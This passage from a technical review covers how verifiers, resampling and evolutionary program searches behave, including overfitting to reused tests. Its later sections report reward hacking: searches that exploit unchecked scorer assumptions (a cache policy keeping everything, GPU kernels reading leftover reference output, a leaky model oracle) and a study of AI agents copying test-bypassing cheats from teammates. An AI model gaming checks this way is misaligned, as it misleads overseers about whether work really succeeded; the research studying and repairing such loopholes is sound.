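Many verifiers return a score, and the user decides how high it must be. Let π be the generator's accuracy on a task, T the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and F the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A loop that returns the first accepted candidate then has an accuracy of

πT / [πT + (1 − π)F],

and it needs 1 / [πT + (1 − π)F] draws on average. A stricter threshold lowers both T and F. It makes the result more accurate only if F falls by a larger proportion.

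Here is an example for a generator that is right 10% of the time:

| Threshold | Correct candidates accepted (T) | Wrong candidates accepted (F) | Accuracy of the result | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 10% | 50% | 6 |
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 85% | 17 |
| Very strict | 10% | 0.1% | 92% | 92 |

Plotting T against F for every threshold gives the verifier's ROC curve, a standard way to display the two kinds of error. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that the generator's accuracy on a task and this curve together determine how both resampling and best-of-n behave on it. At the strictest thresholds, only the ratio T/F matters, which is the slope of the curve where it leaves the origin. If the slope is s, both methods approach an accuracy of

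sπ / (sπ + 1 − π).

In the example, if T and F shrink in proportion beyond the very strict setting, the slope stays at 100 and the accuracy at 92%, however many draws the user takes. A test suite that passes every correct program and a share F of wrong ones has a slope of 1/F, so this formula reduces to the earlier c/(c + f).

For best-of-n, the probability that a wrong candidate wins has a fairly short derivation:

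1. Any of the n candidates could be the wrong winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − π.
2. Describe a wrong candidate's score by F, the share of wrong candidates that score at least as high. If there are no ties, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Another candidate scores lower with probability ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)), and all n − 1 others must do so.

The accuracy of best-of-n is therefore

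1 − n(1 − π) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF.

If the ROC curve flattens steadily from left to right, as in the table, this accuracy never falls as n grows. It can fall only if the curve steepens somewhere, which happens when a band of higher scores contains a larger proportion of wrong answers than the band below it. This probably happened with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

Small searches depend mostly on the other end of the curve, where the verifier rejects only the worst candidates. Two verifiers can behave the same there and still differ completely on the highest-scoring candidates. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the accuracy of best-of-n stays below 100% in the limit, its results up to any fixed n can be matched arbitrarily closely using a verifier that eventually gives 100% accuracy, or using one that eventually gives zero. If we assume the curve bends steadily, accuracy can't fall, but it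 could still stop rising, reach 100%, or end up anywhere in between.

Their experiments showed the same problem on a smaller scale. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave nearly identical results up to three draws and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as verifiers in small searches but not in larger ones. A trial with a handful of samples therefore can't show which verifier to use for a thousand.

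Resampling until a candidate passed a threshold also beat best-of-n at the same average number of draws, although the advantage disappeared in large searches. Best-of-n always draws n candidates, even when an early one is excellent. Resampling can stop at that candidate and use the saved draws on runs where good candidates take longer to appear.

A second analysis arrives at the same ceiling from a different starting point. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, treat selection as moving probability from the generator's outputs to correct ones. They limit how far the result may depart from the generator and measure the gap between a method's success rate and the best rate possible within that limit. The gap goes through three stages as the limit loosens:

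- At first it widens, because the best possible result improves faster than a method with an imperfect verifier can.
- Next, it narrows if the verifier accepts fewer outputs than are truly correct, provided that the verifier is better than chance. If the verifier accepts more than are correct, the gap keeps widening.
- Finally it levels off, and loosening the limit further has no effect.

The final gap is exactly f/(c + f), the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues express it partly through Youden's index, T − F, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one no better than chance. The index alone is a poor guide on hard tasks. For example, the tests have an index of 0.98 in the task with the 4.8% ceiling.

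### What happens when researchers vary the verifier

The formula also predicts how much a better test suite should help. The table gives the ceiling for tests that accept every correct program.

| Wrong programs rejected | Generator right 50% of the time | Right 10% of the time | Right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 57% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% | 2.0% |
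| 75% | 80% | 31% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% | 50% |

On hard tasks, most of the benefit comes from catching the last few per cent of wrong programs. If a generator is right 1% of the time and the test suite catches three quarters of its wrong programs, resampling can raise its accuracy to at most 3.9%, however many programs it samples.

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, varied the verifier in this way on 28 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They chose problems that the language model Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 512 attempts but in fewer than 70% of them. Four of their seven verifiers rejected about 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's wrong programs. The other three used the public tests (about three per problem), the private tests (about 38 per problem), or both sets combined. The combined set also served as the measure of true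 quality. Even the verifier that rejected 75% of wrong programs used only 1.5 tests per problem on average.

A larger budget improved resampling mainly when the verifier was strong. ACE, a method that revises the model's instructions after each test result, also depended on informative tests and gained nothing when the verifier accepted everything.

Another method, functional majority voting, can sometimes beat the simple ceiling because it chooses among programs that pass. It runs them on the same inputs, without needing known answers, and picks one whose outputs agree most often with the others'. Voting did well when the correct behaviour was the most common, did much worse when it was second most common, and failed when it ranked third or lower.

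Yoshiyama and colleagues' own method trains the generator without using the target problem's tests. One copy of the model invents related practice problems, each with a reference program that supplies the answers, and another copy trains on them. Without a verifier, the method raised the average share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. Its results were roughly the same across all seven verifiers, and it had the highest average score with each.

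The scoring complicates that comparison. Each method submitted eight programs per problem, and its score was the share of correct programs among those that passed the verifier. With the full test suite as the verifier, one correct program among the eight is enough for a perfect score, so the score measures coverage when the verifier is strong and average accuracy when it is weak. When no program passed, methods that work in rounds kept their score from an earlier round, while single-round methods scored zero. This favours self-play when the verifier is strong. Self-play also takes much more computation than drawing eight samples, because for every target problem the model attempts 384 practice solutions in each of 50 training steps.

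The gain came almost entirely from the 19 problems that the model already solved more than 10% of the time. On the nine harder problems, self-play made almost no difference with any verifier. With the strongest verifiers, self-play did slightly worse than sampling from the untrained model, because the tests could still pick out the rare correct program.

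## Why do evolutionary program searches flatten, and how much of their gain survives fresh tests?

An evolutionary program search builds new programs from the ones it selects, so a program with a misleading score can become the parent of dozens more. In resampling, accepting a wrong program affects only that one result.

Building on earlier programs also makes these searches worth running. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit with a research agent from Meta that writes machine-learning programs for past Kaggle competitions, which are public contests in predicting hidden data. They ran eight copies of the agent in parallel and recorded where the chosen program would have finished on the contest leaderboard, on a scale where 100 is first place. The average position rose from 64.0 after 24 hours to 65.2 after 72 when the copies started every program from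 scratch, and from 71.8 to 76.0 when they built on programs in a shared archive.

### Luck on a finite test set

Suppose that every program a search produces is right on 50% of all cases, and the scorer tests each one on the same 100 cases. The scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 100 programs will appear about 62.5% accurate and the best of 1,000 about 66%, but each would still be expected to score 50% on fresh cases. A chart of the best score rises quickly and then ever more slowly, much like the chart of a search that makes real progress and then stalls.

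An archive preserves these lucky scores. Suppose the loop has recorded a score of 62% for one of these programs, and the generator then writes a program that is truly 55% accurate. If the two programs' errors are unrelated, the new program, though better, has only about a 7% chance of beating the recorded score. The loop will probably miss a real improvement, and the chart will look flat even though the generator is still producing better programs.

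More test cases reduce the problem. With 5,000 cases, the best of 1,000 such programs would appear only about 52.3% accurate.

Reusing the same cases can do more damage when earlier scores guide which programs the search writes next. Suppose the cases are yes/no questions and every program guesses at random.

1. Score each program on the 100 cases, and reverse all the answers of any program that scores below 50%. The programs now average 54% on these cases.
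2. Combine them into one program that answers each question by majority vote. Each vote is right 54% of the time and the votes are independent, so the majority is right more often than any typical program.

| Programs scored | Best single program | Majority vote | Either one on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 60% | 50% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 99% | 50% |

None of the programs had access to the answers, but most of the answers could be reconstructed from the scores alone. An evolutionary search wouldn't normally follow this procedure, but it does combine programs that scored well on the same cases.

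Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard result to limit this effect. Suppose the final program must be one of M possibilities, fixed before anyone looks at the n test cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every possibility is then within

√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true accuracy. If the search draws programs independently, M is just the number of programs. If it reacts to scores, each different sequence of scores could lead to a different final program, so M is the number of possible sequences, which can be enormous.

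Bertran and colleagues therefore tested a scorer that reveals only whether a program has beaten the best so far. With 50 programs and 5,000 test cases, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement. The error bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so the seventh record-holder's score is still within 4.7 points of its true value, with 95% confidence.

### What happens during a run

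Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 evolutionary searches of 100 iterations each in a dataset called EvoTrace. The searches used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models. Six of the 16 tasks ask for mathematical constructions. The other ten come from ALE-bench, a collection of AtCoder programming contests in which programs earn points for good solutions to problems too hard to solve perfectly. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can rerun any recorded step or change part of it.

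The median run reached its best score about three quarters of the way through its budget on the mathematical tasks and about halfway through on the contests. Pelleriti and colleagues call this pattern "jackpot-then-flat", but a mathematical run typically had only 25 flat iterations at the end. The ancestry of the best programs is stronger evidence of wasted effort, because the median chain of parents back to the starting program had six steps in mathematics and four in the contests. Most iterations therefore produced programs that were not ancestors of the best one, though some of these may have helped as examples in later prompts.

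The searches also kept restoring code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. In one run on the Heilbronn triangle problem, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again.

This figure probably overstates the waste. Restoring a line after a failed experiment can be the right decision. The paper's main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to its appendix, the 30% also includes lines restored with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs, but some growth is expected because deleted lines accumulate.

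The format of the edits also seems to matter. On one contest problem, lines that reappeared with different numbers made up 20% of the code changes when DeepSeek's reasoning model edited an existing program, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

#### Which edits help

A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping categories, and it agreed fully with a human on 74.5% of a sample of 200. Tuning numerical constants was the most common kind of edit. But three rarer kinds were more likely to raise a program's score:

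- Adding or removing an external library had 3.58 times the odds of improving the score, based on 104 edits.
- Making the code faster without changing its output had 1.61 times the odds, based on 464 edits.
- Replacing a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds, based on 1,075 edits.

The first result is the least certain, because external libraries were the one category on which the model and the human agreed poorly. These are also correlations, and most edits belonged to more than one category. In the clearest example of a new library, the same edit also replaced the whole algorithm. Tuning had some use too, since it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits.

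#### How much tuning alone can recover

If late progress comes mostly from adjusting constants, a conventional optimiser should be able to do the same job. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this on 36 programs from the middle of runs. A language model chose up to eight constants in each program. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results so far to predict which values to try next, then tried 24 combinations of values.

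Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of them, the researchers compared the tuned score with the best score of the full evolutionary run, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. The most extreme case was a Heilbronn problem, where evolution reached 0.521 after 100 iterations and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

So on these tasks, the later iterations often achieved no more than 24 low-compute trials of different constants would have. The search still had to find the program worth tuning. Fifteen programs are too few to estimate what share of evolutionary gains tuning could replace. Some of the improvement from tuning may come from running the same algorithm for longer, because the constants could include the number of restarts or steps.

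#### Lucky programs and lucky scores

EvoReplay also tested whether the breakthroughs were repeatable. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score, the researchers sent the original prompt to a language model ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's.

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. However, the 76% is a share of the breakthrough's total score, not of its gain over the parent. If the parent already had 90% of the breakthrough's score, a replay that reached 76% was worse than the parent. Many breakthroughs may therefore have been lucky draws from the generator. Unlike a lucky score, a lucky draw is harmless, because a good program stays good however unlikely the generator was to produce it.

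### Public and private scores in programming contests

Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the ten contest problems using AtCoder's private tests. They compared each run's starting program with the program that had the best public score. The results are in AtCoder rating points.

| Framework | Runs scored | Public and private scores both rose | Private score fell despite a public gain | Largest private gain | Largest private loss |
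|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | None | 45 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 489 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1,735 | 1,995 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2,194 | 1,610 |

The private score rose along with the public one in nine runs, fell in nine, and did not change in twelve. On problem ahc024, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, even though its public score rose. On ahc027, three of the four frameworks lost private points, which may reflect a gap in that problem's public tests rather than a weakness in any one framework.

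The sample is too small to rank the frameworks. Even if the 30 runs were a random sample, the true share of runs that lose private points could be from about 17% to 48%. For ShinkaEvolve's six runs, the range is 10% to 70%. The paper reports that two frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but three exceed 30% in its own counts.

The count also gives small and large falls equal weight. Two of the nine falls were of three points or less, and only three were larger than 200. Pelleriti and colleagues do not report what caused the largest ones. A program could lose the same number of points by doing slightly worse on every private test or by crashing on a few.

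### Machine-learning agents

Agents that write machine-learning programs have a similar pair of scores. They usually compare programs on a validation set held out from the training data, while the competition's test data measures true quality. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied several agents over 24 hours on MLE-bench Lite, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions. For one agent, AIDE, the medal rate implied by validation scores kept rising, but the actual rate on the test data levelled off and dipped slightly.

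To find out where the gains were lost, the researchers let some agents use the test scores. They compared two greedy agents, which always build on the current best program, with a tree-search agent and an evolutionary one. Using test scores throughout raised the medal rate by 15.0 and 16.6 percentage points for the greedy agents, 9.4 for tree search and 12.4 for evolution.

When test scores were used only to choose the final program after an ordinary search, they still added 9 to 13 points. This closed the whole gap for tree search and evolution, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. The agents had therefore found better programs than the ones they submitted. The greedy agents lost the rest during the search, probably because an agent that builds only on the top-scoring program wastes more effort when that program scored well by luck.

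The 9 to 13 points are an upper estimate of what better selection could achieve, because the winner's curse affects test scores too. Toledo and colleagues propose a remedy that takes the three programs with the highest validation scores and counts the best test result among them. This added about 10 points, which is also an upper estimate for the same reason.

#### Noise or memorisation?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Toledo's, later reproduced the stall and removed it. In the version that stalled, each agent chose its own validation data and reported its own scores. Its average leaderboard position was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. In the other version, a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden tenth of the labelled data, and the final program was chosen using a second hidden tenth. This version improved from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same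 period and ended less than four points below the result of choosing the final program by test score.

Choosing the final program with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with the second tenth of the data, which the search had not used, and test results kept improving either way. This is good evidence that the agents were not overfitting the reused data within 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier stall to noise in the evaluation, such as lucky choices of validation data.

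But the new procedure also stopped agents from reporting their own scores, some of which were wrong for reasons other than chance. In one case, a bug in the evaluation code gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data. The experiment shows that better scoring ended the stall, but not how much of the stall was caused by chance and how much by faulty evaluation code.

#### Why research agents often overfit so little

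Bertran and colleagues suggest why reusing validation data often does little harm. A successful machine-learning method usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and an optimiser, so it has little room to encode the quirks of a validation set.

They tested this with Claude Opus agents on eight datasets. After one agent had searched for a good model, another compressed the first agent's method into a summary of at most 32 tokens. A third agent, with the training data but not the validation data, largely matched the original performance from that summary. Agents also did as well or better when the scorer revealed only whether each model had beaten the previous best.

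The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. These gaps disappeared when a new agent worked from the short summary. Each validation set had at least 5,000 examples, so the results are weak evidence about searches that rely on a hundred test cases.

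Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, from September 2026, tests newer models on 29 research tasks. Each model works for 24 hours and receives validation scores, while a hidden test measures its progress. On average, hidden-test results were still improving at the end. Across models, the number of programs submitted had a weak negative correlation with results (−0.26).

The models also differed in how much they relied on tuning. In samples of 200 rounds per model, 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rounds only adjusted the settings of an existing method, compared with 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Claude Fable 5.1. Models that test variants privately before submitting will seem to tune less, so these figures do not show that tuning holds the others back.

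Bespoke Labs also tested a one-sentence hint, condensed from the lessons of earlier runs, on 22 of the tasks. On a scale where a strong reference solution typically earns 0.5, the hint raised Claude Opus 5's hidden-test score in a short run from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 for the full research run. It raised Muse Spark 1.3's score from 0.403 to 0.447, close to the full run's 0.449. Much of what the long runs gained evidently came from lessons that fit in one sentence and still helped on data the agents had never used.

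### Attributing a plateau to the generator or the scorer

A held-out check is most useful here if it covers the starting program and every program that held the record during the run, because the results then show whether and when a gap opened between the public and fresh scores. If no gap opened, the scorer probably isn't the cause of the plateau.

The size of the gap between validation and test scores is less informative than how much it grows during the search. Bespoke Labs warn that a gap alone does not prove overfitting. The hidden test cases may be harder, for example, in which case the gap should already exist for the starting program.

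Choosing again from the existing archive, as Toledo and colleagues did, also helps. If an independent measurement finds a much better program there, the generator had already produced it and the loop failed to select it. This takes two fresh sets of cases, one to choose the program and one to measure it, because otherwise the new winner's score will be inflated too.

If the archive holds nothing better, the next test is to keep the scorer and change the search. Oved and colleagues found that the last doubling of independent samples improved the best circle packing by 0.00%, but evolution reached better packings, so the flat curve reflected a limit of independent sampling rather than of the problem. Bayesian optimisation can similarly show whether a search has found a good algorithm but tuned it badly. Which change to the search works best depends on the task. In *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark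 of 18 machine-learning research tasks, a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search, but an agent that explored more widely whenever progress stalled beat both.

Fresh test cases won't reveal a flaw they share with the original tests, as with the sorted test lists. On a transaction-scheduling task, one evolutionary method seemed to beat independent sampling by a factor of five. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and checked whether they had scheduled every transaction, the advantage fell to 2%.

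## What loopholes do program searches find, and how do they spread?

The scheduling programs that Oved and colleagues reran had scored well because the scorer never checked that the schedule included every transaction. In most documented loopholes, the scorer similarly measures something sensible but depends on an assumption it doesn't check, and the search eventually produces a program that violates that assumption.

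### Outputs that nobody checked

When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which entries to keep. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to write such policies. Their scorer ran a model with the reduced cache and measured its accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of long-prompt tasks.

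The scorer did not check how many entries a policy kept. In one run, an edit deleted the few characters of code that trimmed the list of entries to the budget. The new policy kept the whole cache and got an artificially high score.

Legitimate policies could hardly compete with that. When the cache had to shrink by 88%, even the best policy in the study scored below an uncompressed cache in every setting. In the last stage of the main search, evolution raised the score only from about 91.2 to 91.4, so a modest exploit would have outranked the real improvements.

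Poudel and colleagues repaired the scorer by making it check the output before measuring quality. A policy that selects individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number of distinct, valid entries. If it doesn't, the scorer marks the output as invalid instead of giving it a low score. The size check is looser for policies that keep whole blocks of tokens, including the study's best policy, because their totals depend on how the blocks are chosen. The exploit came from a separate, larger run, so it doesn't explain the best policy's results.

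The redefined list that a mathematician reported to Bäuerle and colleagues relied on a similar assumption in the scorer, that the program's output was an ordinary list. The scorer could avoid the problem by copying the entries into its own list and counting those.

AlphaEvolve cannot modify the scoring function, but this protection fails if the scoring function runs the candidate's code. When Bäuerle and colleagues observed Google's own experts using the system, they saw some programs raise their scores by returning an unexpected type of object. Other programs' scores rose gradually by chance, without real progress.

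An AlphaEvolve run can take several days and thousands of calls to a language model, so discovering a loophole afterwards can mean a lot of wasted time and computation. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore built a test stage into their interface, where users try out the program and the scorer in a sandbox before launching a run and inspect the scores and pictures of the resulting construction. A *critique agent* also scans the setup for known reward-hacking patterns. The scan helps with loopholes that someone has seen before, but its known patterns can't include new ones, and the researchers acknowledge that some features of a problem emerge only during a long search.

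### Approximate calculations

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried with AlphaEvolve concerned how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. A function f scores

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x)f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)²,

and a higher score is better. The scorer estimated these integrals numerically, from a finite number of function values. That works for reasonably smooth functions, but AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the estimates were badly wrong.

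Earlier proofs had shown that the best possible score was between 0.37 and 0.411, so any score above 0.411 had to be an error. On several related problems, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose integrals a computer can calculate without this kind of error. AlphaEvolve then improved the published bounds. The researchers say they would use the same restriction if they tried the first problem again.

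Another flaw was harder to see because every graph AlphaEvolve produced was genuine. The task was to find graphs with as few triangles as possible at every edge density, the share of possible edges that a graph contains. Each program returned 100 graphs. The scorer plotted their triangle densities against their edge densities, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better.

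Joining two achievable points with a straight line is valid only if every point on the line is also achievable. At an edge density of 1/2, a graph can be triangle-free, and at 2/3 the lowest possible triangle density is 2/9. Halfway between them, at 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve chose its points so that the lines cut off as much of the curve as possible, which gave an area smaller than the known optimum.

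The researchers replaced the straight lines using two facts about graphs:

- Removing edges never adds triangles, so they drew a horizontal line to the left of each point.
- Adding edges raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density, so they drew a line with a slope of 3 to the right.

At any edge density, some graph has no more triangles than these lines indicate. The area below the lines therefore can't be smaller than the optimum, whichever points a program chooses. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. The repair closed the loophole completely because it replaced an approximation with a proven bound.

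Sometimes the researchers anticipated the loophole. In a problem about long cylinders that must all touch one another, a search could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel. To prevent this, the researchers had the scorer check that every contact lay inside a cube with sides of length 100.

### A language model that gave away the answer

Georgiev and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve write programs for a guessing game. A program earned 1,000 units for identifying a hidden function. It could spend 1 unit to get the function's value at a point, or 10 units to send a simple question to a language model that had been given the function and instructions never to reveal it.

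The researchers had to test each program on about a hundred functions, with several questions for each, so they could afford only a very cheap model. When a question was worded a certain way, the model sometimes repeated the whole formula in its answer. The best programs then differed mainly in how quickly they got the formula.

The researchers next limited the model's answers to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the model from revealing the formula, but the cheap model they used often gave wrong answers. A more accurate model would have made every evaluation more expensive.

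### Faster code for graphics processors

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search that rewrote common machine-learning operations as faster kernels. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. The search's scorer compared each kernel's output with a reference program's output and measured the kernel's running time.

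Outside engineers reran some of the published kernels and found that one with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was three times slower than the standard code. Part of the problem was that a kernel could receive, for its own output, a block of memory that still held the reference program's correct answer. A kernel that skipped the calculation could therefore pass the comparison.

Sakana acknowledged the flaw within days and withdrew the affected claims. It also said the search had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Clearing the memory before each test would fix the original flaw but not the others. In some tasks, for example, the correct output hardly depends on the input, so a kernel can match it without doing most of the computation.

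A team at the company later published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It runs each kernel under more varied conditions and covers the calculations needed to train a network. It is harder to pass without doing the required computation, but like any such benchmark, it tests only a finite number of inputs.

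### Cases outside the scorer's data

A program that exploits no loophole can also fail on cases the scorer never tests. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method of tiling an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible for every n, but they scored programs only on values of n that were perfect squares. One program was optimal for every perfect square and inconsistent for other sizes.

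Google faced a version of this problem when it used AlphaEvolve to design activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. These probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) started the search from an existing design and scored each new one on a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks.

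The study's validation data contained only short prompts, because training on long ones would have made the search require much more computation. A design that did badly on long prompts could therefore still have looked good in validation. The test data also included long prompts, conversations with several turns, and attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

The search found a probe that, with an estimated probability above 95%, outperformed the other baselines on the test data. But the run produced some odd changes in its later stages, and the gains on test data were smaller. Some of the shortfall may be chance, because a probe's results vary considerably with the random numbers used to start its training. Kramár and colleagues found that when they trained a probe many times and kept the version that did best on the validation data, it tended to do better on the test data too.

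### How an exploit takes over an archive

Once an exploit enters the archive of an evolutionary search, it can displace honest programs in five steps:

1. A program with an inflated score enters the archive and ranks above the honest programs.
2. The controller selects it as a parent, often more frequently than the others because its score is higher.
3. The language model edits the parent. Unless the edit happens to change the part that causes the exploit, the child keeps both the exploit and the high score.
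4. The children enter the archive and displace honest programs.
5. The remaining honest programs have fewer children. A good idea that needed several more edits to show its value may never get them.

An exploit can spread quickly, even if the controller doesn't favour high scores when it chooses parents. Suppose an archive keeps the 20 highest-scoring programs, and one of them contains an exploit that gives it a higher score than every program without the exploit. The controller picks each parent at random from the archive. A child of a program with the exploit inherits it 80% of the time, and each child that does replaces the lowest-scoring program without it.

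When k of the 20 programs contain the exploit, the next candidate adds another program with the exploit with probability 0.8k/20, so the average wait is 25/k candidates. Adding up the waits from k = 1 to k = 19 gives about 89 candidates before all 20 programs contain the exploit. About 71 of those candidates are needed to fill the first half of the archive with exploits, and the other 18 fill the second half. If the controller always edited the highest-scoring program instead, filling the archive would take about 24 candidates.

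Archives that maintain separate populations or keep the best program of each type slow the spread of an exploit. They don't necessarily stop it, because programs can move between populations, and the same exploit may work in programs of many types.

An exploit can also spread without any shared code. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each new program starts from the best construction found so far and is scored on whether it improves that construction. If the scorer has accepted an invalid construction with an impossible score, every later program starts from that one. A program that produces only valid constructions then cannot improve on it, even if it would have done well from a valid starting point.

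Even after the scorer is repaired, the controller will keep selecting the exploits until someone rescores them, because their old scores are still in the archive.

### Copying from a shared record

Prompts in evolutionary search usually include other high-scoring programs as inspiration, so the model may also copy an exploit from one of them into a child program whose parent did not contain it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such copying among AI agents that share a record of their work. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models, counting each working session as one agent.

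The agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. They had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

In most team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' submitted code. An automatic label marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. The results below are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. They come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

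| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
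| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The 94% comes from teams that produced their own cheats, and those teams may have had problems that were easier to cheat on, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. When the record held no cheat, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 96% when it held one accepted cheat. For gpt-4.1 the share was 9% without the planted cheat and 86% with it, and for gpt-5.6-terra it was 17% without and 58% with.

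Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. Copying was less common when an AI reviewer assigned the labels. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

Vaid considers two explanations. One is that an accepted cheat may act as permission. Agents copied the same cheating code far more often when it was labeled as accepted. The statement about which code is accepted also had a large effect on its own. After reading it, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such statement.

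Agents may also learn a method from the record that they would not otherwise have tried. No honest program could pass, so the only working example available was a cheat. Showing single agents a cheat as anonymous, unlabeled code raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. This would explain why a rejection helps only partly, since agents can still read the rejected code.

Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment with unlabelled code and a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record had little effect. With the note, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without it.

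Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Starting from one planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

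In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. The gap was smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, at 39% compared with 32%.

The results vary widely between models. About 80% of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and language models made the final decision about which submissions counted as cheating.

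#### How this differs from an evolutionary archive

In Vaid's experiments, an agent wrote its own program and could ignore the record. In an evolutionary search, the child program starts as a copy of its parent, so it keeps the parent's exploit unless an edit removes it. The language model doesn't have to recognise the exploit or choose to use it. A model that never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments could still pass one on while improving another part of the program.

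The experiments also did not select work by score. Agents saw accepted and rejected work side by side, while an evolutionary controller mostly shows the model the programs that scored well. Exploits would therefore probably spread faster in an archive than in a shared record. But most archives drop invalid programs or give them very low scores, so an exploit that the scorer catches will seldom appear in a later prompt.

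Also, no honest program could pass Vaid's tests. In most evolutionary searches, honest programs can score well, and the prompt may not forbid the exploit. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict how often a model would copy an exploit from an archive. They do suggest keeping rejected exploits out of later prompts, because a label may not prevent copying. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

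### When exploits count as progress

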